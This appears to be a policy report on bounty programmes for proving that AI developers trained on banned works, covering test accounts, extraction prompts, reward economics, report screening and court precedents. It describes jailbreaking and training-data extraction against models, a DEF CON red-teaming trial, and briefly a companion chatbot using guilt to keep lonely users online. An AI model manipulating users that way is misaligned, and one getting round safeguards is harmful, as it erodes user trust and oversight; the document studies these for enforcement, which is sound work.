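Hunters should switch off web search, uploaded files and any memory of earlier conversations. But with an ordinary account, they may not be able to tell whether the product used a stored document or passed the question to an exempt model. It would be safer for the developer to provide test accounts and certify that they connect to one named model with no outside sources.

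Anthropic's free test version is a good precedent, except that it includes the company's current safeguards, because those are what its hunters are testing. In a datarail bounty, the safeguards only obstruct the search. A hunter who has to jailbreak a model might also be searching one that recalls less, since Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of expert science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Developers should turn off the filters that block recitation on test accounts wherever they can do so safely.

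The best version to test for pre-training data is often the base model, which is the model before its developer trains it to hold conversations and refuse requests. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a hunter can supply the opening of a paper and see whether the model produces the rest. But a base model may answer questions about weapons that the finished product would refuse, so developers have good reason not to give it to hundreds of outsiders. Testing the base model would also miss any listed work that the developer used only in later training.

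A reasonable compromise is for hunters to work on the finished model and for a few vetted inspectors to repeat promising tests on the base model under the developer's supervision. If the developer has published the base model's weights, hunters can test that model themselves.

The programme must also check that the test model is the one customers use, since a developer could supply a cleaner one. Staff could give both models the same long list of prompts and investigate any marked differences in their answers. This would not catch every substitution, so the developer should also have to certify, under penalty, that the two models have the same weights.

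### Repeating the result

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a listed passage once and something else the next time. OpenAI requires hunters who report a hijacked agent to show that the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold is a sensible test of danger because an attack that rarely works will harm fewer people.

Requiring a model to recite a passage consistently would be a poor test of whether it trained on that passage. A model that recites 300 words of a paper once in 100 attempts has almost certainly trained on that text or a copy of it, because a match that long is very unlikely to occur by chance, even in 100 attempts. Repeating the result is still useful because it shows that the hunter did not invent the output or use an account with web search.

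The programme should set a maximum number of attempts instead of a minimum success rate. If a passage appears half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five attempts. If it appears 1% of the time, they need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Hunters should record the model version and the settings that control randomness, because a passage that appears regularly under one setting may almost never appear under another.

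### Keeping the text out of the prompt

Anthropic's public challenge is a precedent for handling hunters who supply part of the answer. One participant used a jailbreak to get through all eight questions, but supplied parts of the answer to pass the last one and had to change the jailbreak substantially for some of the others. Anthropic judged the jailbreak borderline universal and paid an additional prize.

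A training-data programme must be stricter. OpenAI's requirement that hunters start from a clean chat would help, because it prevents them from pasting in the paper earlier in the conversation. But hunters do need to supply a little of the text so the model has something to continue.

The rules could let hunters quote up to 40 words from the work, provided those words come before the passage they claim. The rules should forbid summaries of that passage and count only words that the model adds. If the model stops partway through, hunters could ask it to continue but not correct its mistakes or supply the next word.

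### A specimen scope statement

The following example statement assumes that the law bans training on works from a public list. Its numerical limits are starting points that the programme should test before offering money.

The programme rewards proof that a developer trained a model on a work on the public list. Hunters may test any model version named on the programme's website, using the programme's test accounts, with web search, memory and file access switched off. They may use jailbreaks only on these accounts. The model must produce at least 100 consecutive words of a listed work in a new conversation, and passages that also appear in permitted texts do not count. The prompt may quote up to 40 earlier words from the work, but must not quote or summarise the claimed passage. Hunters must submit all prompts, outputs and settings, including failed attempts, and staff must be able to reproduce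 the passage within 300 attempts. All passages from one work in one model version count as one finding. The programme does not reward explanations of research, answers to psychology questions, refusals, manipulative replies or findings about exempt models.

Under these rules, the 821-word block that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from GPT-4.1 would have been long enough to qualify if the Harry Potter novel had been on the list. The rules would have excluded the model's convincing imitation of *A Game of Thrones* and a correct statement of the 1992 estimate of loss aversion.

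The rules also exclude the behaviour that worries Skladany most. A hunter might discover that a companion chatbot uses guilt to stop lonely people from logging off, which could matter far more to the public than a chatbot reciting a page of an economics journal. The programme could not pay for that report, but its website should direct the hunter to an authority that can act on it. Google similarly has a separate channel for content problems.

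## Setting rewards and choosing who pays

A software company that pays for a bug report can fix the flaw, but an AI developer that pays for proof of a datarail breach gets evidence against itself. Someone else must therefore fund datarail bounties, or a law must give the developer a reason to pay.

### The developer, a regulator or a fund

Developers sometimes pay for evidence about their own training data. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) invites bug hunters to report training data extracted from its language models, but only as a privacy or security issue. A company can reward such a report without admitting to an offence, but under a datarail, rewarding a report of text extracted from a listed psychology paper would be an admission.

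The law could make it less expensive for a developer to report a finding than to conceal it, for example by reducing the fine if the developer passes a hunter's report to the regulator within a week and raising it sharply if it does not. Hunters should also send every report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. Otherwise the developer could pay for the hunter's silence and quietly add a filter. Even under these rules, a developer that ran the bounty would want to keep rewards low and interpret the eligibility rules narrowly.

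A regulator loses nothing when a report proves true, and can offer the same reward for every developer's models. Its main weakness is its budget. Skladany notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started with $10 million in 2024. Twenty rewards of $50,000, the amount OpenAI now offers for a universal biology jailbreak, would use a tenth of that, not counting staff costs.

The third option is a separate fund. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers from a fund of money collected from companies and people who broke securities law. A datarail fund that relied on fines would start empty, and would stay empty if developers obeyed the ban. It would also give its managers a financial interest in upholding reports. A levy on developers, based on their revenue or the computing power they use for training, would bring in money whether or not anyone violated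 the ban.

The levy is probably the best choice, with the regulator setting the rewards and any fines going to the general treasury. Developers would then pay for the bounty without controlling it, and nobody who judged a report would gain from a conviction.

### What other schemes pay for evidence of rule-breaking

Under a 2018 law, New York City pays a quarter of the fine to anyone who submits a video of a truck idling for more than three minutes, or more than one minute beside a school. The reward on a $350 penalty is $87.50. By 2023 the city was receiving tens of thousands of complaints a year, and a few people who filed regularly were earning tens of thousands of dollars. The video shows the whole offence, including the number plate, the running engine and the time. To get equally direct evidence, a bounty hunter would have to watch the developer load the banned paper into the dataset.

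Facebook, now Meta, launched a more comparable program in April 2018, soon after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have misused data on millions of Facebook users. *Data Abuse Bounty* (Greene, 2018) explained that the company would reward people with first-hand knowledge and proof that an outside app had passed on users' data for sale, theft, scams or political influence. Facebook set no maximum reward, and mentioned that its best bug reports had earned as much as $40,000. It was paying for evidence of other companies' violations, and could shut down the offending app.

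In 2019, the year Facebook extended the bounty to Instagram, a report to the scheme led it to remove apps whose makers were being paid by other companies to include malicious code, according to SecurityWeek. Meta's *Data Abuse Bounty program*, a page last updated in July 2024, lists average rewards of $37,250 for reports of this kind, $1,600 for other misuse of data and $500 for leaked access tokens, which let an app act on a user's account. It does not list the number of rewards, so a few large payments may account for the highest average.

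Meta requires reporters to have "specific and direct knowledge" of the abuse and tells them not to investigate on its behalf. An app maker's employee, for example, might have seen the contract for the sale of the data. A datarail hunter has no such knowledge and must investigate to find anything. Meta can follow up a tip with an on-site forensic audit, and warns that an investigation may take several months or longer.

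Google started a similar programme for Android apps, Chrome extensions and other software that uses its services. It offered up to $50,000 for verifiable and unambiguous evidence that a developer was misusing people's data, and said it would remove the app or extension responsible (Bacchus, Porst and Mutchler, 2019, *Expanding bug bounties on Google Play*). An outsider could find some of this evidence by running an app on a phone and recording what it sends to which server. A chatbot's user cannot observe the collection of training data in this way, because it happened before the product existed.

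On the same day, Google extended a separate bounty for security flaws to every app in its store with at least 100 million installs, even if the developer had no bounty of its own. That programme had paid out more than $265,000 by then, including $75,500 in July and August 2019, after Google widened its scope and raised its rewards. An outside payer can attract hunters to other companies' products, but it can also withdraw. Google stopped accepting reports at the end of August 2024, SecurityWeek reported, citing improvements in Android's security.

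American law offers much larger awards for evidence of fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. It has awarded more than $2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. Many recipients worked for the company they reported and could read its internal accounts and messages. The SEC also accepts independent analysis of public information, which is closer to what a bounty hunter does. But AI developers rarely publish their datasets, so hunters usually lack an equivalent of the published accounts that a financial analyst can check against other records.

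The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when someone defrauds it. They usually receive 15–25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25–30% if it does not. These suits brought in more than $2.4 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The Act could apply to a datarail if a developer sold the government a model and falsely certified that it complied. A typical informant, such as a hospital clerk who has seen bills for treatment that no patient received, can often show that the hospital knew the bills were false, but someone who extracts a passage from a model can't tell from it what the developer knew.

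An engineer who assembled the dataset could supply file lists and internal messages, which would be better evidence than anything a bounty hunter could extract. Insiders also risk their careers by coming forward, so lawmakers should offer them a separate award, perhaps a share of the fine.

A fixed sum suits hunters better than a share of the fine. They would not have to wait years for a court to settle the amount, and they would be less tempted to plant evidence. A tenth of a $10 million fine is $1 million, which would be a strong temptation.

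### How reports respond to pay

Economists use elasticity to measure the percentage change in the number of reports for each 1% change in the reward. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to study what makes hackers submit reports. Sridhar's Stanford thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, put the median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. At that rate, doubling the reward would increase reports by only about 10–20%.

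The best hunters may respond more strongly to higher rewards than averages show. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for flaws in its most important systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the lowest tier stayed the same. Over the next six months, Google received about 37% more distinct bugs a month than before. For high- and critical-severity bugs, the average payment more than tripled but the number of bugs rose by only about 55%, an elasticity of 0.24.

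Reports of exceptional quality rose much more, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. That gives an elasticity of 1.34, although there were few such reports and the plausible range runs from 0.36 to 5.39. Reports on the most important systems also increased sharply. There was no clear increase in reports to two other Google programmes that had not changed their rewards, but Wang and colleagues caution that outside events could explain part of the result.

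The number of newcomers each month hardly changed. The higher rewards seem to have attracted a few very productive newcomers and drawn experienced hunters towards harder targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs incidentally and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, while professionals choose targets by the size of the reward. Extracting 100 consecutive words from a journal article is probably work for professionals. A datarail programme should therefore offer a large reward for that result, rather than smaller ones for weaker evidence.

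It would compete with the developers themselves for those professionals. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws in November 2026, and the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. It now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses. In a thesis, Sridhar found that new programmes reduce the number of reports existing ones receive, so a well-paid datarail bounty might leave fewer people looking for security holes.

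OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports. A datarail programme could likewise pay a bonus for a complete record that staff can reproduce at the first attempt.

Hunters consider more than the posted maximum. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), seven hunters said a reward table poorly predicts what they will earn, because their earnings depend more on how many bugs they expect to find and on possible bonuses. Three looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Seven wanted pay to reflect effort as well as results. Paying for effort matters for a datarail because most searches would find nothing.

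### A hunter's calculation

A hunter who thinks there is a 5% chance of winning a $25,000 reward would expect to earn $1,250 on average, enough to pay for about 21 hours of work at $60 an hour. In Anthropic's first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each, so a reward of this size could plausibly attract similar effort. At the same odds, a $50,000 reward would pay for about 42 hours.

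The 5% figure is a guess, but it is close to the rate at which Meta has paid for bug reports. Over ten years, Meta received more than 150,000 reports and paid for about 7,800 (Meta, 2021). It paid out just over $14 million, an average of roughly $93 per report submitted. Skilled hunters presumably earn far more per report, and careless ones almost nothing.

The calculation changes when several people search and the programme pays only the first. If n equally skilled hunters each have an independent chance p of finding the same passage, and the reward is R, each can expect to earn:

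E = R × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one hunter succeeds. Dividing it by n gives each hunter an equal chance of being first.

| Hunters | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected pay for each | Hours that pay covers at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,250 | 21 |
| 10 | 40% | $1,003 | 17 |
| 50 | 92% | $462 | 8 |
| 183 | Over 99.9% | $137 | 2 |

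Each hunter can still justify about 16 hours of work when there are ten hunters, but not when there are 183. In practice, hunters search different targets, so the losses are smaller than in the bottom row. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30–40% of bounty submissions are duplicates. If 35% of successful searches earned nothing because they were duplicates, the original $1,250 would fall to about $810, or less than 14 hours' pay. The reward would have to rise to about $30,000 to cover 16 hours again.

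The table also assumes that the hunters succeed or fail independently. With a datarail, they all fail if the developer obeyed the ban. Suppose the 5% is instead the chance that the developer broke the rule in a way that any competent hunter would discover. Ten hunters would then share an expected $1,250, or $125 each, enough to pay for about two hours of work. Hunters earn less as developers comply better, so a successful ban could drive away the people who check it.

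The programme could avoid this by paying for some searches regardless of what they find. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google offered a one-time grant of $1,337 to researchers who had submitted at least two successful reports in the previous two years, according to PortSwigger's *New web targets for the discerning hacker*. At $60 an hour, that would pay for about 22 hours of work. A datarail programme could offer similar grants to proven hunters in return for a full record of their attempts, including the failed ones, which it needs for its statistics. A hundred grants of this size would cost $133,700.

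A hunter can now leave an AI agent to try passages overnight, so the cost of a search is increasingly the cost of computing. That lowers the reward needed to attract any one hunter, but more people can then afford to take part, and they will submit more duplicate reports. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues studied an earlier surge of hunters on the platform Bugcrowd during the pandemic in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*. Duplicates of valid reports rose disproportionately, according to a summary in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026).

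In Oyama and colleagues' model, experts keep joining a bounty programme until the expected profit from searching only just covers the cost of following the programme's rules, such as identity checks or a required demonstration of the flaw. In their main example, a rise in that cost cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9 while the bounty stays the same. The exact numbers depend on their assumptions, but demanding rules can also reduce participation in a datarail. Hunters who must record every failed attempt will expect to be paid for that work.

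Private programmes, which invite a limited number of hunters, reduce duplication. They attract fewer reports than public programmes, but the reports may be better (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025, *Bug Bounty Platform Openness*). More than 90% of new programmes on Bugcrowd are private, according to the research network CEPR.

Because the list of banned works is public, a datarail programme could also reserve a different part of it for each hunter for two weeks. Software bounties mostly lack this option, since nobody knows in advance where a bug will be. A hunter who extracted a reserved work would have no rival for the reward. When the reservation expired, another hunter could try the same works.

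Where duplicates still occur, the programme could split the bounty between the people who report the same finding, as PortSwigger reports Mozilla began doing for bugs. Splitting leaves the average hunter's expected pay unchanged, but it makes earnings less dependent on luck and gives hunters time to document their work. It would also reward a second, independent extraction, which makes it less likely that the first hunter faked the result. The programme would need to verify identities to stop one person from claiming several shares through multiple accounts.

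### Bad incentives and how to limit them

Hunters may split one discovery into many to collect more rewards. The rule of one finding per work and model version stops them from claiming a reward for each page of a paper, but a developer that copied an entire journal archive could still owe $25,000 for each of 40 papers, or $1 million for what may have been a single mistake. The terms of Meta's *Data Abuse Bounty Program* require reporters to put everything they know about one app in a single report. A datarail programme could pay the full reward for the first work found in a model and perhaps $500 for each further one, up to a limit, which would still give hunters some reason to show how large the breach was.

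Holding a finding back can pay when rewards rise over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) describes a reward that starts at R₀ and grows steadily to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new bugs:

R(t) = R₀ + ε × t

Here t is time and ε is the amount added in each period. If the reward is $25,000 and grows by $500 a week, a hunter gains on average by waiting another week if the chance of a rival reporting first is below about 2%. The programme should therefore keep the reward fixed during each round. If it raises the reward later, it can pay the difference on recent bounties, as OpenAI agreed to do for those awarded in the 30 days before its November increase. Because hunters use the programme's own test accounts, staff can see when a passage first appeared and refuse to pay if the hunter took more than two weeks to report it.

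An engineer who knows what is in a dataset could tell a friend which passages to try, in return for half the reward. Even if the breach is real, the engineer may have added the forbidden paper in order to sell the tip. Meta bars its employees and their immediate families from its bounty, but not their friends. A datarail programme should also make hunters declare any help from insiders and recover the money if they lie. The separate award for insiders would help too, since an honest engineer would earn more by reporting directly. Anyone who deliberately put the material in the dataset should get nothing.

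Rival developers could pay hunters to attack a competitor's model. The programme should still accept true findings from these hunters, because rejecting them would protect a developer that broke the law. However, small companies could face constant searches while a large one escaped attention because few rivals were willing to pay for attacks on it. Hunters should disclose who funds them, and the programme should direct its grants towards models that few people have searched. Its staff can also test every developer's models equally with their secret set of passages.

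Hunters would be less tempted to plant a listed paper online for a developer to collect if doing so earned them no money. Meta faced a similar problem with scraped data, which people gather from its sites with automated tools. If it paid cash for reports of scraped datasets found online, someone could scrape the data and then report it, so Meta rewards these reports only with donations to charities the reporter chooses. A datarail programme could do the same whenever unexplained copies of a work had appeared online shortly before a developer collected its data.

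Donating the reward removes the hunter's profit but would not discourage a rival who wanted the developer fined. Before upholding such a report, staff should search web archives for the earliest copies of the material and ask the developer which pages it collected. If the hunter or an accomplice posted the material, the programme should reject the report, ban the hunter and recover any earlier payments obtained the same way.

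If hunters earned more for more alarming reports, they would have a reason to make chatbots write scripts for pressuring lonely or indebted people and to publish the most effective ones. Paying the same for every listed work, however harmful its contents, removes that reason. Hunters should submit their evidence privately and lose the reward if they publish manipulative material obtained during the search. They should also earn nothing for extracting a work they wrote or distributed themselves. Otherwise, someone could write a persuasion manual, promote it until the regulator banned it, and collect a bounty for every model that had learned it.

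## Checking reports and hearing the developer's reply

Before a datarail programme pays a hunter, its staff must confirm that the model recited the passage and that the words came from the listed work. They should start with the quickest checks. Software can compare a transcript with a paper in seconds, but searching for every textbook that quotes the paper may take a day, and a dispute with the developer may take months.

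### What a report must contain

A report should include the model version, the test account, and the matching passage from the listed work, with its edition and page, as well as the full record of attempts and settings that the scope statement requires. The hunter should also list where they have looked for quotations of that passage.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before designing their FLARE-AI reporting form. Developers told them that they need to know four things to fix a flaw: the model, its version, the user's location and the access route, such as a website or another company's product. Of these, most existing forms have a separate field only for the model's name. The version matters even more for a datarail, because a developer may have trained one version on a listed paper and removed the paper before training the next.

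The people who check reports want more detailed forms than hunters do. Forms in the 12 surveyed systems range from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. FLARE-AI has 17 to 30 fields but requires only six, and the first answers determine which later questions appear. Hunters can also use it to send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. This would help with a datarail, because developers often collect the same web pages, so several models might reproduce the same paper.

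A datarail form would need extra fields for the matching passage and the failed attempts. But hunters would work on the programme's own test accounts, so software could fill in the version, settings and transcript.

### The flood of AI-written reports

AI tools have made reports much easier to write than to check. Some of the best public evidence comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that in September 2025 seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four reports a week, and that each took from hours to several days to assess.

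Many of the reports were worthless. One from May 2025 included convincing but fake output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs, and attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist in curl. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026).

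Stenberg tried several remedies. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which worked to some degree. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, though early figures suggested that this made little difference.

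Invented reports had practically disappeared between the spring and the autumn, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), but the maintainers were now receiving far too many reports, most of them accurate. AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds that arrived over the previous few months. The maintainers had already refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). For several days in October they received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. They then told reporters to file minor flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them, and to report only serious ones privately.

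A report can be accurate and its conclusion still wrong. In November, an Anthropic service that scans free software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg sorted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were bugs that did not threaten security, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

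A datarail programme should expect similar mistakes. A hunter's AI agent might correctly report that a model recited 150 words of a listed paper, but fail to notice that a permitted textbook quotes all of them.

Google's open-source bounty, which pays between $100 and $31,337, has had more trouble with false reports. In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof, such as a test that reproduces the flaw (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). It still accepts reports about the security of its software supply chain and expects to give an update on the programme in early 2027.

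GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, kept its bounty open but split it in two from 27 July. Researchers with a good record can join a permanent invitation-only programme that pays $1,000 for a minor flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. They qualify with one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. Everyone else receives $250 to $10,000. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub also limits people without a track record to a few reports, up to four at the start.

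GitHub's limit on newcomers would suit a datarail if the programme verified identities, so that nobody could avoid the limit by opening new accounts. Lower pay for newcomers would make less sense, because proof of a breach is worth the same whoever finds it. A ban on AI-written reports would be hard to enforce and would exclude good evidence. Closing the bounty for months, as Google did, would be worse for a datarail than for ordinary software, because developers would know when nobody was looking for breaches.

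### The first screen

Suppose a programme receives 2,000 reports a year, of which 2%, or 40, are valid. That rate may be pessimistic, since about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a fix in the first year of Google's rewards for bugs in its generative AI products, according to Brown and Jaycox's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024). If a full check takes two hours, checking all 2,000 reports takes 4,000 hours.

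Now suppose a quick first screen keeps 95% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones.

| | Without a screen | With a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that need a full check | 2,000 | 234 |
| Valid reports among them | 40 | 38 |
| Share that are valid | 2% | 16% |
| Hours of full checking | 4,000 | 468 |

The screen saves 3,532 hours, or about two years of work for one person. If screening takes three minutes a report, it uses 100 of those hours. The programme also loses two valid reports, so two hunters go unpaid and two breaches may go unpunished unless someone else finds them.

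Spot checks would be a poor way to recover valid reports that the screen rejects. It rejects 1,766 reports, two of them valid, and fully checking 100 at random would take 200 hours for an 11% chance of including at least one valid report. It would take less work to tell hunters which test their report failed and let them resubmit it once.

The savings also depend on how convincing the invalid reports are. If AI tools make them convincing enough that 60% get through, staff have to check 1,214 reports, which takes 2,428 hours.

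A datarail programme has an advantage over curl because software can check most of its entry requirements. It can compare the transcript with the test account's log, which would expose a fake transcript, and check whether the prompt and the recited passage meet the programme's word limits.

### The trial at DEF CON

The closest trial of such a procedure took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). The organisers had published a model card, a document describing what a model can do and what it is for, and deliberately filled it with claims that no model could meet. Hunters had to show that OLMo violated one of these claims.

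The judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They asked whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the model card. They received 200 reports and paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges worked in layers, starting with the checks that took the least effort, and sent most reports back at the first layer. The most common reason was that the hunter had shown a single example of a known weakness, but the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

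To keep hunters interested, the judges introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Hunters could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the judges had excluded jailbreaks from the smaller reward. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to build systematic cases and earned $2,350.

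A single long passage can prove a datarail breach, so that programme would not need to tell isolated failures from systematic ones. It would still need to explain its standard of proof, preferably with examples of accepted and rejected reports. McGregor and colleagues recommend publishing such examples because their judges spent much of the event explaining what a good report looked like.

The trial also showed that judges can easily misunderstand the system they are judging. While processing reports, they found that their connection between OLMo and its safety filter was more permissive than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. One participant also showed that OLMo would give legal advice, some of it wrong, and the model card could be read as supporting that use. Another document ruled out legal advice, but the organisers had not given it to participants. They then amended the card.

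Software recorded every prompt and answer, so hunters could not show only the attempts that suited them. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. A datarail programme should therefore compare a hunter's claims with the log even when the transcript is genuine.

The trial doesn't show how a developer would behave with more at stake. The Allen Institute helped judge reports about its own model, and accepting one required little more than a small payment and an edit to a document. But OLMo would be a good model for a rehearsal, because its training data is public. Staff could judge practice reports, look up the right answers in the data and count their mistakes before they accused a commercial developer.

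### Reproducing the passage and tracing its source

Once a report passes the screen, a tester with no ties to the hunter or the developer should repeat the successful prompt in a new conversation. The tester does not need to repeat the hunter's whole search. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to begin continuing the first Harry Potter novel, and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A tester limited to 300 attempts would probably fail with GPT-4.1 from scratch, but would have a much better chance with the successful prompt.

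Next, the tester should try the same method on control passages from similar papers too recent to be in the model's training data, using openings of the same length and the same number of attempts. If the model produces those passages too, the report fails.

The tester should also prompt the model with passages from the listed paper that nobody seems to have quoted. If the model can continue several of them, a quotation in a textbook is no longer a plausible explanation. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the paper wasn't in the training data.

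The tester then searches web archives, digitised books and journal databases for other copies of the passage that existed before training. Suppose the model recited 180 consecutive words, and a permitted textbook quotes the first 60. The other 120 words still exceed the minimum of 100. If the textbook quotes the middle 60 instead, only two separate stretches of 60 words remain, so the report fails even though the developer may well have used the paper.

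The search should cover both exact copies and near-copies. It needs someone who knows the literature and can guess which textbooks and lecture notes quote the paper. The DEF CON judges likewise had to consult specialists, including legal experts.

### Notice and the developer's reply

Staff should save all this evidence before they contact the developer. After extracting the books, Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Three acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. Companies often retire old models, so this may have been unrelated to the notice, but a regulator who still needed to test that model through the interface would have been too late. The law should therefore require developers to keep a reported model and its training data until the case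 is over.

The 90-day wait is a custom from software security, where it allows time for a fix. A developer accused of breaching a datarail first has to search its own dataset, for which 30 days might be enough. It could reply that the work is not in the dataset, that the words came from a permitted text, or that training began before the work had been on the list for 90 days. It might also accuse the hunter of feeding the passage to the model. The developer should have to support any claim about its data with a search that an inspector can repeat, since nobody else has the dataset.

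OpenAI has already used some of these arguments in court. The New York Times sued it in December 2023 and presented examples of a model reproducing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. OpenAI complained that the Times had got these examples through abnormal prompting. It said the Times had made many attempts, put parts of the articles in its prompts, and used methods that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. In 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead, and in 2026 Ahmed and colleagues still listed the case as ongoing.

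In a datarail case, an abnormal prompt would not matter, because a prompt cannot add a paper to the training set of a model that has already been trained. The terms of use would not matter either, since hunters would have permission to use jailbreaks on test accounts. OpenAI's other two objections, about text in the prompt and about many attempts, are more serious. Staff can answer the first with the control passages and the second with the hunter's record of failures.

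### What courts have made of extracted text

A German court has accepted a chatbot's answers as proof that a model had memorised a text. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which represents German composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA had used simple prompts, such as asking for a song's chorus, to get ChatGPT to reproduce lyrics from nine songs. The court reached its finding on memorisation by comparing the answers with the original lyrics, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

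Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. That rejection would help a datarail programme, because hunters cannot locate a paper inside a model's weights either.

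But both sides in the Munich case agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and disagreed only about whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it in the legal sense. A datarail tribunal would usually have to decide first whether the developer used the work at all, a question the Munich court could skip.

The judgment is not yet final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and it was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. By then GEMA had also won most of a case in the lower court against Suno, whose AI generates music, though that judgment was not final either. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using at least one of them, "Forever Young", during development.

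American judges have had less extracted text to consider. Ahmed and colleagues describe two rulings that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Both judges noted that the writers who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Evidence like the Harry Potter extraction might have made those cases harder for the developers, but a court could still have found the copying fair.

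European copyright law has exceptions too. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the Munich court held that Germany's exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of text) did not cover OpenAI's conduct. A datarail case would not involve arguments about that exception, but it would raise others that copyright law mostly does not address.

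| Question | In a copyright case | Under a datarail |
|---|---|---|
| Which works count? | Works still in copyright | Works on the public list, whatever their age |
| Must the accuser prove training on the work? | Not always, since copies in the output can themselves infringe | Yes |
| Does it matter which document the words came from? | Usually not, because an unlicensed copy on another website is still a copy | Yes, because a quotation in a permitted textbook is a defence |
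| Can a good purpose excuse the use? | Sometimes, for example as fair use | Only if the model is exempt |
| Does it matter how hard the text was to extract? | It may affect who is responsible for the output | Only if the prompt supplied the words or the number of attempts makes chance plausible |

The third question matters most for a bounty. If ChatGPT had learned GEMA's lyrics from a fan's website, the songwriters could still have complained that OpenAI had copied their words. But a developer does nothing wrong under the datarail if its model learned a paragraph of Kahneman and Tversky from a permitted textbook. A tribunal that borrowed the Munich court's reasoning without also checking for other sources could therefore rule against an innocent developer.

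### The finding and the appeal

A small panel that took no part in the testing should read the evidence and the developer's reply, and publish its reasons. Its verdict should be either "proven" or "not proven", because a report that fails on a quoted passage does not clear the developer. Until testing of that model ends, the panel can leave out of the published version any details that would help the developer hide other listed works.

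Hunters and developers should both be able to appeal to a different panel. The hunters' right of appeal matters because overworked staff will be tempted to dismiss difficult reports. The curl team discussed rejecting all minor vulnerabilities, but the CVE programme, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known flaws, has an appeals process. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl refused to register a real flaw, someone else would.

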